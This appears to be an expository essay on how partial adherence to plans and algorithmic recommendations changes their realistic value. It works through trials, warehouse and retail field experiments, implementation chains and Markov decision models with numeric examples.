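Sometimes a study changes how people carry out the plan. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (Ross, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) discusses X:BOT, a trial that compared two medications for opioid addiction. One was an injection of naltrexone, which patients can start only after three to ten days without opioids. The other was buprenorphine combined with naloxone, for which a few hours may be enough. In X:BOT, 72% of patients assigned to naltrexone and 94% of those assigned to buprenorphine started their medication. In another trial, only 47% and 73% did. X:BOT paid participants for their time and gave them longer and more frequent contact with staff, and Ross and colleagues believe that patients in ordinary care start less often than its participants did.

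Their correction uses a ratio, $\delta$, of the starting rate in ordinary care to the starting rate in the trial. If $m$ is the trial's starting rate, and $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the risks of relapse for patients who do and don't start, then for patients of a given type

$$\text{risk in ordinary care} = \delta m R_1 + (1 - \delta m) R_0$$

Suppose that 90% of patients who never start their medication relapse, against 50% of those who start naltrexone and 55% of those who start buprenorphine. (These three risks are invented, but the starting rates are real.) The formula then gives the following risks of relapse:

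| | Naltrexone | Buprenorphine |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts | 50% | 55% |
| Starting rates in X:BOT | 61% | 57% |
| Starting rates in the other trial | 71% | 64% |

With these risks, naltrexone would be better if everyone started treatment, but buprenorphine is better at either trial's starting rates. An evaluator who applied the X:BOT result directly to ordinary care would choose the right medication but estimate its advantage at four points instead of seven.

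According to Ross and colleagues, most applications ignore the difference, which amounts to setting $\delta$ to 1. The data needed to estimate $\delta$ are often missing. Their own target population came from a national database of admissions to treatment facilities, and they had no data on which medication those patients were assigned or whether they started it. They therefore suggest trying a range of values, or drawing values at random from a plausible distribution, and reporting how much the answer changes. With the invented risks, varying $\delta$ from 0.65 to 1 gives a relapse rate for naltrexone between 61% and 71%.

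The method assumes that the payments and extra visits affect relapse only by helping people start. It also assumes that people who start in the trial resemble people with the same measured characteristics who start in ordinary care. The second assumption is doubtful because some participants would never have started without help, and they may also find it harder to stay off opioids afterwards.

### Where the probabilities come from

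A *pilot* is the most direct source of evidence, since it shows people carrying out the actual plan. Pilots are usually biased because they give people too much help, as in X:BOT or the Salt Lake contraceptive initiative, where pill users had free refills and careful counselling. If the health service will keep providing that help, it is part of the plan, and the evaluator may use the pilot's figures unchanged. If not, the evaluator should adjust the figures as Ross and colleagues do, or run a second pilot with ordinary staff and an ordinary budget.

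*Adherence records* cover far more people, observed under normal conditions, and can be detailed enough to predict departures case by case. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. The researchers identified the orders on which workers were more likely than not to overrule the algorithm, and changed the recommendations for those orders. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

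A log that records only that workers didn't follow a recommendation doesn't show whether the change helped. The algorithm didn't account for goods that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. They also switched to larger boxes, perhaps to save themselves effort.

Records can also lack the outcomes that matter most. A doctor who overrules a machine's recommendation to take a biopsy never learns what the biopsy would have found. In a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan, summarised by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, even a rational decision-maker in this position may never learn how good the machine is and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

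In *reference-class forecasting*, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the forecaster picks a class of similar past plans, finds out how people carried them out, and uses that record as the starting estimate. The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the new plan, but only with good evidence. The order matters because people who begin with the details of their own plan tend to imagine it going well.

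For example, a clinic may expect 85% of its patients with high blood pressure to be taking their tablets properly in three years. The World Health Organization reported in 2003 that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50% (cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet). The clinic should start from about 50% and would need a strong reason to raise its estimate close to 85%. Saying that its patients are motivated isn't enough, because the clinics where adherence was 50% could have said the same.

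The weakness of this method is the choice of class. "Treatment for chronic illness" includes painful injections as well as daily tablets, and the figure is more than twenty years old. A narrower class fits the plan better but contains fewer cases. For naltrexone, the two trials give starting rates of 72% and 47%, and two figures are too few to show how much the rate varies. Trials are also a biased class, because participants in all of them get an unusual amount of attention. When two reasonable classes give different answers, the evaluator should use the gap between them as a rough measure of uncertainty.

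When there are no pilots, records or comparable projects, evaluators have to rely on *expert judgement*. Someone who has run a hospital ward for ten years may know that the night shift will skip the third item on a checklist. But experts can be overconfident or have a stake in the plan, and outsiders can't easily tell which experts have real knowledge. A field experiment on car parts offers some evidence about when such knowledge is useful.

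### Merchants who overrode a tool

An American retailer of replacement car parts had a tool that forecast demand and flagged underperforming products for removal from its stores. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the company's merchants, who decided what the stores stocked, overrode the tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether letting merchants override a retailer's tool helped. For 12 months and more than 30,000 products, the retailer honoured the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Profitability was 5.77% lower in the stores that honoured the overrides. Results from those stores show the realistic value of following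 the tool, while results from the others show its intended value.

For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, so the execution loss was negative. The overrides still caused a loss overall because the great majority of car parts are mature or declining products, for which the tool did better.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think this is because a new product has no sales history for the tool to learn from, while merchants can ask their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers find out early which parts are failing. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers discuss this constantly. The experiment tested merchants' knowledge of products, not how well anyone forecasts behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about how well experts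 predict the way people will carry out a plan. Still, it suggests giving expert judgement more weight when there are few records than when there are many.

The 71.24% on its own says almost nothing about the size of the loss, or even whether there is one. The same override rate went with a gain for some products and a loss for others. An evaluator needs to know which recommendations people reject and what they do instead. (Models of advice that people only partly follow use an adherence level, here about 29%, but also have to specify the decision-maker's usual practice.)

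The 5.77% will not carry over unchanged to other retailers either. Suppose new products would bring in a tenth of the profit if every store followed the tool. Overrides must then have reduced profit on everything else by about 9%, since $0.1 \times 23 - 0.9 \times 9$ is about $-5.8$. At a retailer with the same percentage gains and losses but a faster-changing range, overrides would break even once new products reached about 28% of profit, and above that share they should increase total profit.

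### Plans with many steps

Many plans need a long series of people to do their part, and even if each step is likely to succeed, the whole plan can be unlikely to. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this argument famous in their 1973 book *Implementation*. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts their study of a federal project in Oakland, California, which was supposed to create permanent jobs for minorities. The US Economic Development Administration would pay for an aircraft hangar and terminal, and the company that leased the terminal would expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local leaders seemed to be in favour and there was little conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened.

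Pressman and Wildavsky found no dramatic cause. The project needed numerous approvals, or *clearances*, from many participants, and agreements had to survive after people had made them. If a project needs $n$ clearances, each with an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of getting all of them is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

If the project needs 70 clearances and has a 95% chance of getting each one, its chance of success is less than 3%. This reasoning makes it surprising that any federal programme works, a puzzle political scientists call the Pressman–Wildavsky paradox.

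Bowen replied that clearances are not independent and that a refusal need not be final. Officials may be more willing to approve a project when they see that others have approved it. The project's supporters can ask again, bundle several clearances into one request, or drop its most contentious part.

Suppose a plan needs five clearances, each with an 80% chance of approval. If the clearances are independent and each official decides once, the chance of success is $0.8^5$, or 33%. Now suppose that each official after the first approves 95% of the time if the previous official did, but only 20% of the time otherwise. Each official still has an 80% chance of approving overall, but the chance that all five approve is now $0.8 \times 0.95^4$, or 65%, because each approval makes the next more likely.

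Retries also make the plan more likely to succeed. If the clearances are independent and the planner can ask each official a second time, with the same 80% chance, each clearance succeeds 96% of the time and the whole plan succeeds 82% of the time ($0.96^5$). That estimate is probably too high, since an official who has refused once has shown some reluctance. If the second request works only 30% of the time, each clearance succeeds 86% of the time and the plan succeeds 47% of the time.

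| Assumption about the five clearances | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, one attempt each | 33% |
| Independent, second attempt works 30% of the time | 47% |
| Each depends on the one before, one attempt each | 65% |
| Independent, second attempt works 80% of the time | 82% |

Bowen's reply largely resolves the paradox, but it doesn't show that long plans are safe, because retries take time and delay hurt the Oakland project as much as refusal did. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) argues, more damagingly, that the probabilities have no empirical basis. The formula is extremely sensitive to them. With 70 independent clearances, a 99% chance at each gives the project roughly even odds of success, while a 90% chance at each gives it about one chance in 1,600. Nobody can tell by intuition whether an official is 99% or 95% likely to give clearance. Alexander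 also finds that the model fits only one special case of implementation.

The chain is still a useful warning that small failure rates add up. To make an estimate, the evaluator should find out how many comparable projects were completed, and use the chain only to look for steps that could be merged or removed.

### Signs of a bad estimate

The most familiar sign that an estimate of adherence may be too high is that it comes from a pilot run by enthusiasts, because volunteers may follow a plan more faithfully than the people who will have to use it later. One check is to compare the first sites with the last ones to join. If adherence falls with each new group, the average across all sites so far is too high for future groups, and the latest group is a better guide. Another check is to compare the pilot with similar plans elsewhere. If a clinic's pilot reports 90% adherence to a treatment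 for chronic illness, where 50% is common, either the clinic has found a remarkably good way to improve adherence or its volunteers are more adherent than most patients.

An estimate may also wrongly treat lapses as independent. This usually makes a plan that needs a chain of clearances look worse than it is, but it makes a plan that relies on backups look better. Suppose that a hospital has two nurses check each dose of a dangerous drug, and that each nurse misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, both nurses miss the same error 1% of the time. But suppose the 10% is an average, and each nurse misses 40% of errors on the busiest fifth of shifts and 2.5% on the others. Both nurses then miss an error $0.2 \times 0.4^2 + 0.8 \times 0.025^2$ of the time, or about 3.3%. About three times as many errors get through as the hospital expected, although its figure for each nurse was correct.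 Adding a third nurse would help less than reducing the workload on busy shifts.

A distribution of how people will carry out a plan may ignore how publishing the plan changes their behaviour, and this fault is the hardest to spot. Records from before the announcement describe people who hadn't heard of the plan. If a hospital announces that inspectors will check hand-washing every Friday, staff may wash their hands more on Fridays and no more than before on other days. If it announces that it will judge wards by the hand-washing records they keep themselves, those records may improve faster than the hand-washing does.

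People can also change the execution distribution without trying to get around the plan. In the three-surgeon example, a hundred patients a year have surgery and 87% of them survive. Suppose the health service publicly recommends surgery and the number of patients doubles. If surgeons 1 and 2 are already working at full capacity, the extra hundred patients would all go to surgeon 3, and average survival would fall to 83.5% even though no surgeon had become worse. The usual methods of causal inference assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. That assumption fails here because each patient who gets surgeon 1 takes a place that another patient wanted. Publishing the recommendation in a few randomly chosen towns first would show how patients and doctors respond to it, but could miss the shortage, because the extra patients from a few towns might still find room with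 the better surgeons.

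## Calculating both values and finding where the ranking reverses

Once an evaluator has a value and a probability for each execution, comparing two plans is a matter of subtraction. Write $I$ for a plan's intended value and $L$ for its execution loss, so that its realistic value is $I - L$. If plan A has the higher intended value, plan B has the higher realistic value exactly when

$$L_A - L_B > I_A - I_B$$

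Plan A loses its lead when its execution loss exceeds its rival's by more than that lead. This follows from the definitions, and it means that an evaluator often needs only a rough estimate of the difference between the losses. If plan A leads plan B by 10 points and could lose at most 4 in execution, plan B can overtake it only if people would improve on plan B by more than 6 points when carrying it out.

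In an invented example, a hospital is choosing between two routines for preventing infections. Per thousand patients, the complex routine prevents 40 infections when staff complete it and 10 when they slip, while the simple routine prevents 34 when they complete it and 28 when they slip. If staff slip on either routine with the same probability $q$, slips reduce the average number of infections prevented by $30q$ for the complex routine and $6q$ for the simple one. The complex routine starts with a lead of 6, so it falls behind when $q$ is above 25%. If staff slip on the simple routine only 10% of the time, its loss is 0.6, and the complex routine falls behind when staff slip on it more than 22% of the time. The pill's tiny lead over the copper IUD disappears in the same way.

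### What makes execution losses large

Some steps help only if later steps follow, such as taking the old roof off a house before putting on a new one. Suppose the early steps of a plan cost 8 and finishing it brings a benefit of 10. The intended value is 2, but the realistic value is $10p - 8$, where $p$ is the probability of finishing. If $p$ is 70%, the realistic value is $-1$, so people would do better not to start.

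Small errors also cause large losses when a plan has a narrow optimum. Suppose a farmer can grow a thirsty variety of a crop that yields $10 - 4x^2$ tonnes per hectare, or a hardy one that yields $9 - x^2$, where $x$ is the farmer's error in centimetres of water. Errors reduce the average yield by $4\,\mathrm{E}[x^2]$ for the thirsty variety and $\mathrm{E}[x^2]$ for the hardy one. The thirsty variety yields one tonne per hectare more with perfect watering, but the hardy one yields more on average when $\mathrm{E}[x^2]$ exceeds one third, or a typical error of about 0.58 centimetres.

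A plan can also lead people into situations where their habits are bad. If those situations never come up now, a record of how well people currently do won't show the bad habits. A plan that is good as intended can then become harmful as soon as people follow part of it.

### A model of partly followed advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study this problem with a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the decision-maker is in some state and takes an action, which determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* specifies what to do in every state. The decision-maker has a usual practice, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and receives a recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{alg}}$, from an algorithm. The policy that the decision-maker actually carries out is a mixture:

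$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the *adherence level*, the probability at each decision that the person follows the recommendation rather than their usual practice. The model doesn't distinguish between reasons for departing from the advice, such as a doctor's distrust, habit or better information.

Their main example has five states. A decision-maker starts in State 1 and moves to State 2 or State 3, then to State 4 or State 5, and stays there forever. State 2 pays a reward of 0.1, State 4 pays 1 in every period, and the other states pay nothing. In medical terms, State 2 could be a new treatment that doctors aren't used to prescribing. State 3 would then be the familiar treatment, State 4 lasting recovery and State 5 lasting failure. The policies are:

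| | From the start | After the new treatment | After the familiar treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Familiar treatment | Failure | Recovery |
| Recommended policy | New treatment | Recovery | Failure |

Usual practice handles the new treatment badly, but this does no harm as long as nobody prescribes it. The recommended policy likewise handles the familiar treatment badly, but under its assumptions nobody uses that treatment.

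At a discount factor of 0.5, each period's reward counts half as much as the previous period's. Recovery from the third period onwards is worth $0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 0.5$, and passing through the new treatment adds 0.05. Usual practice therefore returns 0.50, and the recommended policy returns 0.55 if people follow it fully.

If people follow the recommendation with probability $\theta$ at each decision, there are four possible paths:

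| Path | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment, then recovery | $\theta^2$ | 0.55 |
| New treatment, then failure | $\theta(1-\theta)$ | 0.05 |
| Familiar treatment, then recovery | $(1-\theta)^2$ | 0.50 |
| Familiar treatment, then failure | $(1-\theta)\theta$ | 0 |

Multiplying each return by its probability and adding up gives

$$R(\theta) = 0.5 + \theta(\theta - 0.95)$$

The recommendation beats usual practice only when $\theta$ is above 0.95. At 90% adherence it returns 0.455. At 50% it returns 0.275, little more than half of what people would have achieved with no advice, which shows that a policy halfway between two others can be much worse than both.

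The reversal condition gives the same threshold. Usual practice has no execution loss in this model, because people told to do what they usually do will do it whether or not they are following the advice. The recommended policy leads by 0.05 when followed as intended, so it stays ahead only if its execution loss is below 0.05. At 90% adherence its loss is 0.095, so usual practice ranks higher.

### Correcting an instruction nobody expected to need

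Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give a formula for the adherence level at which the best recommendation changes, and at this discount it gives 0.90. The 0.95 threshold is also correct, but it applies to the recommended policy in the table, whereas 0.90 applies to a corrected policy that also recommends the new treatment but sends patients on the familiar treatment to recovery.

Working backwards from recovery gives the 0.90 threshold. Recovery is worth 2 to someone already in State 4, since $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. The familiar treatment is worth half that, or 1, because both usual practice and the corrected policy lead from it to recovery. The new treatment is worth $0.1 + 0.5 \times 2\theta$, or $0.1 + \theta$, because people reach recovery from it only if they follow the advice, so it is the better choice when $\theta$ is above 0.90. The corrected policy returns $0.5 + 0.5\,\theta(\theta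 - 0.9)$.

| Adherence level | Usual practice | Recommended policy | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| 92% | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.509 |
| 90% | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.400 |
| 10% | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.460 |

The recommended and corrected policies have the same intended value, because people who follow either one fully never use the familiar treatment. All the harm from the recommended policy at 90% adherence comes from an instruction for a situation its author never expected. Standard methods for solving these problems find the best action in every state, including states the policy should never reach, so they would normally produce the corrected policy. People who write plans have no such safeguard, so they should include good instructions for anyone who has already departed from the plan.

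The same backward calculation works for larger problems. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the adviser can replace the effect of each action with a weighted average of that effect, with weight $\theta$, and the effect of usual practice, with weight $1 - \theta$, and then solve the new problem with ordinary methods. As adherence falls, the best recommendation stays the same over a range of adherence levels and then changes abruptly. If usual practice is the best recommendation at some adherence level, it is also the best at every lower level.

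### How much harm the wrong assumption can do

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that recommending the policy that is best under full adherence can do arbitrarily worse than usual practice. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100% and any amount of loss, there is a problem in which the recommendation does worse by at least that amount.

The proof uses the five-state example with a discount factor close to 1. As the factor approaches 1, the loss from lasting failure grows, while the reward for passing through State 2 stays about the same. At a discount factor of 0.99, usual practice returns 98.0 and the recommended policy returns 98.1 under full adherence. At 90% adherence, the recommended policy returns 80.5, so the adviser risks a loss of 17.5 for a possible gain of 0.1. The advice improves on usual practice only if people follow it at more than 99.9% of decisions.

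This theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The losses in the proof grow without limit partly because all the returns do. In this example, the loss is never more than half of what usual practice returns, because at most half of the patients end up in failure. If failure were harmful rather than worth nothing, that limit would disappear. The theorem also uses a different problem for each adherence level. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any one problem, some policy that is best under full adherence stays best as long as adherence is high enough.

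Their simulations give a better idea of ordinary losses. One problem is when to repair a deteriorating machine, and another is what dose to give a patient whose health can decline. They compared the policy that is best under full adherence with the best recommendation at each adherence level:

| Problem | Usual practice | Largest loss from assuming full adherence | Adherence needed for no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
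| Machine | Never repair | 13.34% | 88% |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 6.52% | 82% |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 0.97% | 51% |
| Patient | Always a high dose | Close to 0% | 20% |

The loss depends heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice. The best policy gives the sickest patients a high dose. Giving them a low dose instead puts them in danger, whereas a doctor who gives everyone a high dose departs from the policy only by overtreating healthier patients. In the machine problem, the largest loss falls from 13.34% to 4.01% if usual practice is to repair the machine once it has broken. An adviser who knows the adherence level but not the usual practice therefore knows very little about the loss.

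These are simulations, but a laboratory pricing experiment found a similar pattern among real people. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants played firms selling the same product. Customers bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. Some participants could use an algorithm that had learned to keep prices at 4 when playing against itself, and to punish undercutting by dropping its own price to 1. If both firms used it faithfully, they would earn the monopoly profit.

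By the last of five repeated games, prices were significantly lower in the groups that had access to the algorithm than in the group that set prices unaided. This was true whether users could override the algorithm in each round or had to hand over pricing for the whole game. Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted it, depending on the group and the game. Normann and colleagues attribute the lower prices to repeated overrides and to participants who undercut the algorithm's price. The firms would have earned more without the tool. When users had to hand over pricing, the problem was that too few firms adopted the plan, not that they departed from it afterward.

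### When departures help

In the five-state example, suppose that State 5 pays 2 per period instead of nothing. Usual practice now does the right thing after the new treatment but never prescribes it, and the recommended policy does the right thing after the familiar treatment but never uses that. At a discount factor of 0.5, either policy alone returns the same as before, but the mixture returns

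$$R(\theta) = 0.55 + (1-\theta)(\theta - 0.05)$$

At 50% adherence this is 0.775, much better than the 0.55 from full adherence. The execution loss is negative for every adherence level between 5% and 100%.

Departures help here only because the recommendation was poor. The best policy, prescribing the new treatment and then moving to State 5, returns 1.05. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that people can't improve on a recommendation by departing from it if it is already the best policy in the model. This makes the model unsuitable for cases like that of the car-parts merchants, who had information about new products that the forecasting tool lacked.

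*What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) gives an example with two treatments, each of which suits half of all patients. The doctor can tell which treatment suits a patient, but the algorithm cannot. Any fixed choice of treatment succeeds half the time. A recommendation that prompts the doctor to use their own judgement always succeeds, so it does better than any rule the algorithm could impose directly.

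In that example, the doctor follows the recommendation faithfully because it leaves the choice to the doctor. Suppose instead that the algorithm recommends treatment 1 for everyone and the doctor ignores it whenever treatment 2 would be better. The intended value is then 0.5 and the realistic value is 1, so the execution loss is −0.5. The best remedy is to rewrite the plan to leave the choice to the doctor, since making the doctor more obedient would result in worse treatment for some patients.

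### The same adherence level can mean different things

An adherence level of 90% doesn't specify who departs from the advice or when. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that these details sometimes don't affect which recommendation is best. In their random model, people decide independently in each period whether to follow the advice, with an average adherence of $\theta$. In their four adversarial models, people keep adherence at or above $\theta$ but otherwise depart in whatever way does the most damage. These four models differ in whether adherence can vary by both state and period, by state only, by period only, or not at all. The same recommendation is best in all five models.

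This is convenient for an adviser who doesn't know why people depart from the advice. It also means the adviser needs only a lower bound on adherence. If the adviser in the five-state example knows adherence is between 92% and 99%, planning for 92% leads to the corrected policy, which guarantees at least 0.509.

The result applies only to the best recommendation. For any other recommendation, the lowest adherence level may not be the worst. If the adviser issues the recommended policy and knows only that adherence is at least 30%, the worst case is 47.5% adherence, which returns 0.274, compared with 0.305 at 30%. An adviser who has already issued a plan therefore has to check the whole range of possible adherence levels.

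The random model also assumes that people decide afresh in each period. Suppose instead that 90% of doctors always follow the advice and 10% never do. No doctor then mixes the two policies, and the recommended policy returns $0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.545$. If every doctor follows the advice 90% of the time, the recommended policy returns 0.455. The first figure is better than usual practice and the second is worse, even though the rate of following the advice at the start is 90% in both cases.

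Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say it is unknown how their model relates to random adherence that persists over time. The five-state example shows that the best recommendation can differ between the two. At 50% adherence, their model favours usual practice, but if half of the doctors always follow the advice and half never do, the recommended policy is better, with a return of 0.525. Before using the model, an adviser should check in the records whether the same people depart from the advice every time.

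Their model is also much harder to use if people will change their habits in only a limited number of situations, because finding the worst combination of situations, even approximately, is then computationally hard.

### When partial adherence doesn't change the choice

If each decision is separate from the next, partial adherence cannot reverse the ranking of two plans that people follow equally often. Suppose a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, and drug A would improve on usual care by 10 points and drug B by 8. If the doctor prescribes the recommended drug with probability $\theta$ and otherwise gives usual care, the average gains are $10\theta$ and $8\theta$. Partial adherence shrinks both gains in the same proportion, so drug A stays ahead.

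The ranking can reverse only if adherence differs between the drugs. With adherence levels $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, drug A ranks below drug B when $10\theta_A < 8\theta_B$, that is, when its adherence is less than 80% of drug B's. This is why *Policy Learning with Observational Data* predicts adherence separately for each hepatitis C treatment. Each prediction is based on the patient's characteristics and estimated benefit from the treatment, and the model uses only data on people who received that treatment.

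Partial adherence can also be harmless in part of a longer problem. If usual practice achieves the best possible return from some state onwards, the adviser can recommend it there and get that return at any adherence level. The adviser should therefore check whether the new plan would take people into states where usual practice is bad.

### Average, worst case and probability of disaster

Realistic value is an average, so it can hide rare disasters. At 95% adherence in the five-state example, the recommended policy and usual practice both have a realistic value of exactly 0.50. But 9.5% of patients end up in permanent failure under the recommended policy and none do under usual practice, a difference most doctors would care about.

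The two crop varieties give different answers by each standard. Suppose the farmer's watering errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, and that the farmer goes bankrupt if the yield falls below 7 tonnes:

| | Thirsty variety | Hardy variety |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect watering | 10 | 9 |
| Average yield | 9 | 8.75 |
| Worst yield for errors up to 1 cm | 6 | 8 |
| Probability of bankruptcy | 8.3% | 0.5% |

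The average is the right standard when there are many decisions and the mistakes are small enough to offset each other. A company that owns a thousand such farms should plant the thirsty variety, as long as the watering errors on different farms are independent. A farmer with one farm and a large loan should plant the hardy one, because the farmer could lose the farm after one bad harvest, before a good one can make up for it.

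A worst-case calculation is suitable when people have a reason to depart from the plan in harmful ways, as taxpayers looking for loopholes do, or when the evaluator can state a range of behaviour but not probabilities. Its weakness is that the result depends on where the range ends. If the range includes people who ignore the advice completely, the worst case for even the best recommendation is no better than usual practice, so the calculation can't favour any change. In the table, errors of up to 1 centimetre cover about 95% of seasons, and a wider range would make both varieties look worse.

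Ranking plans by their probability of disaster makes sense when losses are irreversible, but it ignores every other outcome, so it would put a safer plan that achieves almost nothing above one that does a great deal of good at a tiny risk. A sensible compromise is to set a ceiling on the probability of disaster and choose the plan with the best average among those that stay below it. With a 1% ceiling on permanent failure, the corrected policy in the five-state example needs about 99% adherence, whereas 90% is enough when plans are compared only by their averages.

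### Choosing a more tolerant plan

When a plan has a large execution loss, the planner needs to choose a plan that tolerates mistakes, have people who make fewer mistakes carry it out, or account for people's likely departures from the plan when making a recommendation.

A standard example of a tolerant plan comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. A learner has to cross a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The squares between those corners are a cliff. The learner loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping onto the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while the path along the far side of the grid takes 17. The learner explores by making a random move 10% of the time.

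Two learning methods settle on different paths. Both keep an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, and update it after each step using the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. *Q-learning* moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *SARSA* moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the learner actually takes next, random moves included. Q-learning estimates what an action is worth if every later action is the best one, which corresponds to intended value. SARSA estimates what it is worth given how the learner really behaves, which corresponds to realistic value.

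Q-learning therefore learns the path along the edge, and SARSA learns a safer path further away. Q-learning gets worse results during learning because it keeps falling off. The edge path passes ten squares above the cliff, and on each one the learner has a 2.5% chance of stepping down by accident. By a rough estimate, the chance of at least one fall is about 22%, so the learner loses more than 20 points on average to save 4 steps. By the same estimate, the edge is better than the far side only if fewer than about 1.5% of moves are random.

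Neither method is always better. If the random moves stop once learning is over, Q-learning's path along the edge is the right one. Similarly, a plan should be evaluated as intended if its users make mistakes only while they are learning it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that work on "exploration-conscious" policies uses nearly the same mathematics as their own model, with random moves in place of usual practice. But a programmer can reduce the learner's random moves at will, while an adviser usually has to accept people's habits as they are.

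Engineers have a similar technique for designs that nobody can build exactly as drawn. In *robust optimisation under implementation errors*, which Dimitris Bertsimas and others have developed, the designer chooses the target $x$ whose worst result is best when the actual value may miss it by up to $\Gamma$:

$$\max_x \; \min_{|\delta| \le \Gamma} \; V(x + \delta)$$

Suppose a crop yields one tonne per centimetre of water up to 5 centimetres and drowns if it gets any more. The best target for a farmer who never misses is 5 centimetres. If the farmer can miss by up to half a centimetre in either direction, the robust target is 4.5. Aiming for 4.5 lowers the intended yield from 5 tonnes to 4.5. But if errors are spread evenly over that range, it raises the average yield from about 2.4 tonnes to 4.5, because a farmer who aims for 5 drowns the crop half the time.

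Grand-Clément and Pauphilet identify three ways the engineering models differ from their own approach: the models deal with a single decision, treat errors as purely adversarial, and leave out what people currently do. Current practice matters because people who depart from advice usually lean towards an old habit. A safety margin that is equal on both sides therefore protects against errors that people are unlikely to make.

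### Improving execution

A partial improvement in how closely people follow a plan can make the outcome worse. In the five-state example, raising adherence to the recommended policy from 10% to 45% lowers its return from 0.415 to 0.275, because more doctors start the new treatment and most of them then mishandle it.

This can't happen if the adviser updates the recommendation as adherence changes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the return from the best recommendation never falls as adherence rises. With higher adherence, an adviser can always reproduce the earlier results by randomly recommending usual practice some of the time, so the best recommendation must do at least as well as before.

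It also helps to know which decision needs attention. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to adherence levels that differ between states. Suppose doctors follow the corrected policy with probability $\theta_1$ at the start and $\theta_2$ after the new treatment. Its return is

$$0.5 + \theta_1(0.5\,\theta_2 - 0.45)$$

This beats usual practice if and only if $\theta_2$ is above 90%. A hospital should therefore teach doctors how to manage the new treatment before encouraging them to prescribe it. If only 80% of doctors managed it correctly, a campaign to increase prescriptions would do harm, and the harm would grow with each additional prescription.

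### Changing the recommendation

The remaining remedy is to leave people's behaviour as it is and recommend something else. The best field evidence comes from Alibaba's warehouses, where workers departed from the packing algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes departures that reflect better information from those that occur because workers cannot or will not follow a complicated instruction.

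Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or to a new one that changed the recommendations workers were likely to overrule. For these targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, a relative fall of 19.3%. Packing time fell by 4.5%.

The packing time is better evidence of success than the fall in departures. An algorithm could eliminate departures by recommending whatever workers would have done anyway, which would achieve nothing. Packing time doesn't measure the whole value, since larger boxes use more cardboard and truck space. Both improvements apply only to the targeted packages, so the effect on the whole warehouse must have been smaller. Still, the random assignment shows that changing the instructions caused the improvement, and the workers needed no new training.

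Several other ways of changing a recommendation use more detailed models of how people respond. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) models the response as a probability distribution $P(a \mid r, x)$ over a person's action $a$, given the recommendation $r$ and the situation $x$. This covers drivers who accelerate a little less than a driver-assistance system recommends, as well as those who ignore it. A mixture of full compliance and usual practice would miss such partial compliance, but it requires estimating only one number, while the more general model needs data on how people respond to each recommendation in each situation.

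People often move only part of the way from their own judgement towards an adviser's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) examines how an adviser who expects this should adjust the advice. Suppose a farmer plans to use 2 centimetres of water, the right amount is 3, and the farmer always averages their own figure with the adviser's. An adviser who recommends 4 gets the farmer to use 3. But a farmer who comes to trust the adviser completely will use 4, and one who discovers the exaggeration may stop listening.

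An adviser can also choose to give no advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* adds this option so that a machine can save its recommendations for critical moments. In the five-state example, the adviser would say nothing about the new treatment unless it expected doctors to follow through.

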